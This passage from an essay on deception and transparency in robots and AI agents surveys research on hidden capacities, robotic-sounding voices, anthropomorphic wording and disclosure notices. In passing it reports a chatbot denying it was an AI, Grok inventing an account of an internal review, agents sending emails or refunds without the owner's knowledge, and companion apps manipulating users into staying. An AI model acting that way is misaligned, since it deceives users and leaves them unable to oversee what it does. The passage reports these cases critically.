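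Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the participants, not the councils, raised the issue of deceiving users. The academics agreed that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma and people's eagerness to identify with machines. Boden and colleagues add that the rule about deception was the hardest to word, and they didn't settle what makes a design deceptive.

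The philosopher John Danaher tried to settle it. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of robot deception:

- **External state deception:** the robot misrepresents something in the world. A medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell her treatment she doesn't need.
- **Superficial state deception:** the robot seems to have a capacity or feeling that it lacks. It might appear to look at someone through eyes that can't see.
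- **Hidden state deception:** the robot conceals a capacity that it has. It might turn its eyes away while a hidden camera goes on recording.

*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), a law review article about privacy and home robots, describes a robot with a hidden second camera. People learn from dealing with one another that someone who looks away can't see them, so they are misled when a robot turns its eyes away but can still see them through the other camera. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) calls designs like this "dishonest anthropomorphism". Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

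A robot can also hide a capacity without using a face. *Block that metaphor* (Grossman, 2018), a column about an early draft of Leong and Selinger's paper, mentions thermal sensors that can see through walls. A householder who doesn't know about them can't protect herself. Grossman also reports a suggestion that regulators should focus on abuse rather than dishonesty, since laws against unfair and deceptive practices already exist.

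Danaher thinks critics are wrong to treat superficial and hidden deception as equally bad. He argues that behavior is the best evidence of what someone else feels, because nobody can look into another person's mind. A robot that consistently behaves as though it cares about its owner gives her the same kind of evidence, and she is entitled to act on it. Painted eyes on a robot that can't see fail this test, because the robot can't tell her what color her shirt is. He calls hidden deception a betrayal and wants special protection against it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) present the opposing view, citing researchers who hold that when a robot appears to suffer, "the appearance is a deception".

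Danaher's argument is reasonable when applied to feelings, because nobody knows how to check for them in a machine. It doesn't extend to actual agency, which people can check. The maker's records show whether an operator was steering, and an agent's settings show whether it may send email. A teleoperated robot that seems to work alone misleads people, however consistently it behaves.

A hidden operator doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of deception, because the maker is concealing a person and not one of the robot's capacities. Danaher's "Cyrano de Bergerac question", which asks whose purposes a robot's signals serve, fits better. The name comes from Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano writes the love letters that Christian signs, and Roxane falls in love with a man who doesn't exist. A guest watching a remotely operated NEO could ask Danaher's question literally, since another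 person is controlling the robot.

AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 498 people each read about a robot that deceived someone in one of the three ways. Participants disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a visitor, which supports Danaher's ranking. They also disapproved of a shop robot that pretended to be in pain, which fits less well with his view that such displays usually aren't deception. They were more tolerant of a care robot that lied to spare a patient's feelings. Participants were reacting to short stories, and someone who had lived with a robot for a year might judge it differently.

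### Making machines seem less human

*AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2025) proposes that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator, a device that sound engineers once used to make actors sound like robots. Schneier and Raghavan argue that labels aren't enough because AI speech will take so many forms, and that listeners need a cue they can recognize within a second in any language.

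A ring modulator multiplies the sound of a voice by a steady tone. Suppose the tone is 50 hertz and one component of the voice is 200 hertz. Then

*sin(2π × 200t) × sin(2π × 50t) = ½ cos(2π × 150t) − ½ cos(2π × 250t)*

The single component becomes two, at 150 and 250 hertz. Every other component splits the same way, so the sound loses the regular pattern of frequencies that a human throat produces. Listeners hear the buzz of an old film robot, but they may still understand the words if the effect is mild.

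Fraudsters would ignore such a rule. Suppose that of 100 calls from strangers, 40 come from people and 60 from machines that sound exactly like people. A listener who assumes that every caller is a machine is right 60 times. If 50 of the machines start to buzz, she can recognize those and assume that the other 50 callers are human, which makes her right 90 times. But the people running the ten machines that still fool her probably have the worst intentions, and they benefit from her new confidence in natural voices. Schneier and Raghavan reply that every security standard has this weakness, and that most AI speech will come from a few big companies' services.

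The rule could also mislead listeners about people. Someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a synthetic voice would sound like a robot on the phone, although she chose every word. A reader who commented on Schneier and Raghavan's essay found such voices grating, which would matter a lot to a blind user who listens to one all day. The essay doesn't report an experiment. A proper test would measure whether people recognized the machine, how well they understood the voice, and how long they could stand it.

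Other proposals concern a machine's words. Freire and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Abercrombie and colleagues, who identify the word "I", emotional language and expressions of empathy as cues that encourage users to see a person. They recommend leaving out such cues when they aren't needed. That is good advice about feelings, but less good about "I", as these invented messages show:

| What an agent might write | What the wording implies | A more accurate version |
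|---|---|---|
| "I'm so excited to sort out your inbox!" | It has feelings about the task | "I can start on your inbox now." |
| "As a mom, I'd choose the second school." | It has a life | "Most parents' reviews favor the second school." |
| "The refund request has been submitted." | Nothing about who submitted it | "I submitted the refund request without asking you." |

In the last row, removing "I" would hide what the user most needs to know. The experiments don't support banning the word either, since Cohn and colleagues found that it had no general effect on how human a system seemed. Emotional wording may have more effect, depending on the setting. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues in which expressions of empathy made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly labeled a chatbot, but not when it had a human name.

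For *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025), Bhat typed the same ten prompts into each of six chatbots in early 2025. When a user mentioned being lonely, Claude answered with phrases such as "I'm here for you". Most of the chatbots also displayed their replies bit by bit, as if someone were typing. Bhat and Long regard this as a false sign of thought because, they say, the system usually has the full answer almost at once. They add that most companies neither explain the display nor let users turn it off. Their objection to the display is weaker than their objection to the phrases, because a language model does produce text one small piece at a time. A gradual display can be fairly accurate if it keeps pace with the model. It misleads when the company slows it down for effect, as Google's engineers sometimes delayed Duplex's replies.

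In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Microsoft AI, went further and called on companies not to build AI that seems conscious. He wanted AI that helps people without presenting itself as a person. He listed features that together make AI seem conscious, including an empathetic personality, claims to have experiences, memory, planning and autonomy. A company can drop the claims about experiences and lose little, but useful agents need memory and planning. A company that followed his advice carelessly might keep those abilities and remove only the signs of them. Users would then think the agent did less on its own than it does.

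### Interrupting the illusion

The philosopher Jonathan Birch is concerned with one impression in particular, that the same lasting companion is present throughout a conversation. He calls this the persisting interlocutor illusion. The software behind a chatbot processes the conversation afresh for every reply and may use a different computer each time. Freire and colleagues describe three ways that Birch suggests to break the illusion:

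- Before a user's first long conversation, a short introduction explains what the system is and how its human-like cues may affect her.
- The chatbot regularly invites her to change its personality, as players do with characters in a role-playing game.
- From time to time, the chatbot drops its character and reminds her that it is an AI playing a role.

The Day study gives only weak support for the introduction, because its participants learned how Day worked only after weeks of chatting. The reminders resemble those that New York and California require for companion chatbots, and nobody has shown that the required reminders weaken attachment.

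The personality settings are the most promising of the three. Someone who moves a slider from "warm" to "blunt" and sees her companion change at once learns firsthand that its warmth was a setting. She might also become fonder of a character she helped make, so a test should measure attachment as well as understanding.

Two papers object to Birch's approach for opposing reasons. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* argues that it isn't enough to stop people from concluding that a chatbot is conscious, because the illusion of a companion can harm them anyway. That seems right, since a user can be sure that her companion feels nothing and still give up her evenings to talk to it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* disputes that there is an illusion, arguing that a language model may count as one lasting conversation partner. If so, a chatbot that broke character to deny this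 would mislead its users.

### Showing what the machine is doing

Someone who sees a robot stop in a hallway has to guess whether it is waiting for someone to pass, planning a route or running out of power. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving robot transparency*, tested a display that shows a robot's decisions as it makes them. They ran one test online, with a video of the robot, and another in person. In both, people who saw the display understood the robot's behavior substantially better than people who saw only the robot.

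The researchers were also surprised that, in one condition, people who saw the display were more likely to believe that the robot was thinking, although they didn't rate it as more intelligent. These people weren't necessarily mistaken, since the display showed a machine choosing among possible actions, which some people would call thinking. But an accurate cue can therefore make a machine seem more like a mind, and a designer who judged cues only by how human they made a machine seem might reject this one.

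A robot can also announce its choices aloud, which helps people who can't see a screen. Wortham and Rogers tested this in *The Muttering Robot*, and in their first experiments it improved understanding about as much as the display. *Using Other Minds*, a thesis that covers both methods, reports that both worked with a diverse, international sample. Neither method has to run all the time, and in a home, most people would probably want the announcements to stop after a day or two.

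Understanding how a robot works can also help people use it. Hindemith (2021), in *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency*, used visual programming to teach people how a robot's control system worked. Those who knew more about the system were significantly better at getting the robot to reach its goal. Some of them may have been quicker learners, and so better at both understanding the system and using the robot.

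In *SHRIMP* (2026), people gave a robot household tasks, such as setting a table and preparing a snack. They rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit its plan than when it showed no plan (p = 0.026), and 19 said that seeing the steps helped them understand. The ability to edit the plan may explain part of the difference. People can also mistakenly feel that a system is transparent, as programmers did when they trusted a coding agent's plan to match what it would do.

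Labels help people who see a robot only on video. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) reports an experiment with 9,341 people in six countries. Participants found it hard to distinguish real footage from computer graphics, and autonomous robots from teleoperated ones. When the videos left these details out, people overestimated what the robots could do. Clear disclosures improved their judgment on all these points. The improvements were statistically significant, but even small ones would be in a sample that large, so the result is stronger evidence that labels help than that the benefit is large.

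The table compares the tests:

| Cue | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live display of a robot's decisions (Wortham and colleagues) | Understanding of its behavior | Substantially better |
| The same information, spoken (Wortham and Rogers) | Understanding of the robot | Better, by about as much |
| Lessons on how the robot works (Hindemith) | Success in reaching the goal | Better among those who knew more |
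| A plan that users can see and edit (*SHRIMP*) | Users' ratings of transparency | Higher |
| Labels on robot videos (Nakajima) | Telling autonomy from teleoperation, and real footage from graphics | Better |
| A chatbot's goals and strategies, shown afterward (Yun and colleagues) | Users' accounts of their chats | Changed, in different ways |

These results concern what people understood, felt or achieved with a cooperative machine. They don't show whether a user would step in before an agent did something she would regret, which matters most for oversight.

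### Lamps, levels and transparency on demand

In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps that show when its Drive Pilot system is driving a car. The lamps go out when the driver takes over. A police officer who sees a driver watching a film can tell from the lamps that the car may be driving itself.

The lamp shows whether software or a person is driving at that moment, which a permanent badge reading "self-driving car" can't do. But pedestrians have to learn what turquoise means, and some drivers might cut in front of a car they expect to brake. A home robot could use the same idea, with one color for software and another for a human operator, but only if makers agreed on the colors.

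In 2025, Kevin Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed five levels of autonomy for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the agent throughout, while an observer can only watch it and stop it. They also suggested certificates that state an agent's level. Naming the user's role is a good idea because it makes clear what is left for the user to do.

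A single level still leaves out too much. The owner of the OpenAI dot in the television example was an observer while it checked prices and an approver when it asked for a refund. She might have thought the dot could spend her money if the certificate gave only the highest level, or that it asked before doing anything if the certificate gave only the level for payments. The levels would be more useful if companies published one for each kind of action, such as reading, writing to other people, buying and deleting.

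Yun and colleagues, who built Day, propose a less intrusive cue that they call "translucent design". A chatbot would normally stay in character, but users could ask about its goals, memory and limits at any time, and then change them in the chat. People who enjoy a character could keep enjoying it and still be able to check what is behind it.

This suits a companion better than an agent. Someone chatting with Day was present for everything it did and could ask about it. The founder whose dot sent 300 emails had no reason to ask, because the emails didn't appear in his chat. When an agent acts out of sight, it needs to report important actions without being asked.

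### When nobody is sure what the machine is

A cue can describe an agent's permissions accurately because someone knows what they are. Whether a system has feelings is harder to know, so cues that suggest feelings are harder to get right. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes an "emotional alignment" policy, under which an AI system should prompt emotional reactions that suit its capacities and moral standing. Its design shouldn't lead people to grieve for a system that has no feelings, or to treat one that can suffer as a mere tool.

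Freire and colleagues point out that designers can follow this policy only if they know a system's moral standing. Schwitzgebel also proposes that developers avoid building systems whose standing is unclear, and build only machines that plainly aren't conscious or that plainly deserve moral consideration. Freire and colleagues doubt that developers could get from the first kind to the second without building some unclear cases in between.

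Suppose a company trains its chatbot to answer every question about its feelings with "I have none." The answer is poor evidence, because the chatbot would give it whether or not it was true. If the chatbot does have feelings, the company has taught users to ignore them. A chatbot's claim to have feelings is also poor evidence if it was trained to make that claim.

Freire and colleagues suggest treating existing systems as non-conscious in practice, since there is no independent evidence that they are conscious, without ruling out consciousness in future ones. They also advise against designs that encourage users to infer consciousness from human-like behavior. A chatbot could follow that advice by answering, "There is no good evidence that I feel anything, but researchers don't have a reliable way to test it." This is less reassuring than a flat denial, and a lonely user may take it as a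 hint that the chatbot does have feelings. But it is more accurate, and the company would have to review it as the evidence changed.

A notice about what an agent may do on its own avoids most of this difficulty, because whether the agent can send email without approval doesn't depend on whether it feels anything.

### Objections from usability and profit

Xiao and colleagues cite work in which human-like cues helped patients stick to treatment after online consultations and made legal tools easier for non-lawyers to use. They describe human-likeness as something designers can increase or decrease in a system's appearance, language, behavior and apparent reasoning. A designer who minimized it in all four to prevent deception would lose these benefits.

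Most products can keep human-like cues and still be open about being machines. Duplex kept its natural voice when it began to introduce itself as automated. Freire and colleagues report that Pavone and colleagues recommend something similar for customer service, combining a friendly tone and a simple avatar with openness about what the system is, for instance through a button that explains how it works. Freire and colleagues also advise designers to consider the setting. A chatty recipe app can do little harm, but a medical or companion chatbot should have only the human-like cues it needs to work.

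Xiao and colleagues would match how human a system seems to how competent it is, but competence is the wrong measure for showing what a system does on its own. An email agent may be good enough at its job to be given a warm, human manner, but the user still couldn't tell from that manner whether it was about to send something. She needs a separate cue for that, however human the agent seems.

Transparency can also make a system harder to use. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) summarizes earlier research on robot operators. Those who got only coarse information often made worse decisions and were less aware of the situation, while detailed information typically increased their mental load. A full record of an agent's steps is therefore useful to an investigator, but a busy owner needs a summary of a few lines, with the full record available.

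The commercial objection is harder to answer, because misleading cues can be profitable. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, people sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot but did not trust it more. A company that earns money from use has a reason to keep its chatbot human-like even if users gain nothing. Freire and colleagues cite a finding by De Freitas and colleagues that some companion apps answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages meant to keep them talking.

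One app in that research, Flourish, didn't do this, so a company can evidently sell a companion without it. But a company that gives up a profitable trick while its rivals keep it may lose customers to them, so voluntary restraint is unlikely to spread far. A common rule removes that disadvantage. It would be easiest to introduce where a few suppliers serve everyone, as with the voice services that Schneier and Raghavan have in mind, or where a large buyer, such as a school district, can write it into a contract.

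Honest labeling also benefits some companies. Figure labels its videos as autonomous, presumably because the label makes its robots more impressive. Nakajima, who argues for a labeling standard, works at a robotics institute. Companies whose robots work autonomously would benefit most from such a standard, because it would keep competitors from getting the same credit for robots controlled by hidden operators.

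### Two sample notices

A useful notice for a machine that acts should show who is acting now, what the machine may do without being asked, and who is watching. The notice below is for an imaginary home robot during a session with a remote operator. It would appear on a small screen on the robot's chest, and the robot would read the first and last parts aloud when a visitor came in.

> An employee of the manufacturer is now moving the robot's arms, and software is generating its speech. Without being asked, the robot may move around the kitchen and hall and pick up dishes. It asks before it opens a drawer or a bag. The employee can see and hear this room until 3:40, and the manufacturer keeps the video for 30 days. Saying "stop" ends the session.

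A guest who noticed that a machine was talking could no longer conclude that nobody was watching. At 3:40 the first part of the notice would change to "Software is moving the robot" and the last part to "No one is watching". If staff could still open the cameras in an emergency, the last part would be false, and the notice would have to mention that access.

This one is for an email agent that is organizing an office move. It would appear at the top of the owner's chat.

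> **Who is acting now:** The agent is writing to movers and insurers for you. It has sent 57 emails since you last looked.<br>
> **What it may do without asking:** It may read your inbox and email anyone about the move. It asks you before it accepts a price, signs anything or sends a document.<br>
> **Who checks the emails:** No person reads the emails before they go out. A program checks each one. You can tap to read them or pause the agent.

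The number matters most here because the founder already knew that his dot could send email. Recipients need a shorter notice, such as "An AI agent sent this for Dana Ruiz, who has not read it", with a phone number for her.

The link to the messages matters too, because it makes checking faster. The user of the email assistant in the earlier example was right to skip a ten-minute check, but if a link cut the check to one minute, it would be worth her time.

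The language model shouldn't write either notice. Day denied being an AI, and Grok described a review at xAI that it had no apparent way of knowing about. The software that controls the permissions and counts the emails should fill in the facts, so that the notice changes when the settings do. For the robot, the "who is acting" line should come from the system that connects the operator's headset. An inspector could then check the notices against the connection records to see whether the manufacturer ever displayed "Software is moving the robot" while an employee was logged in.
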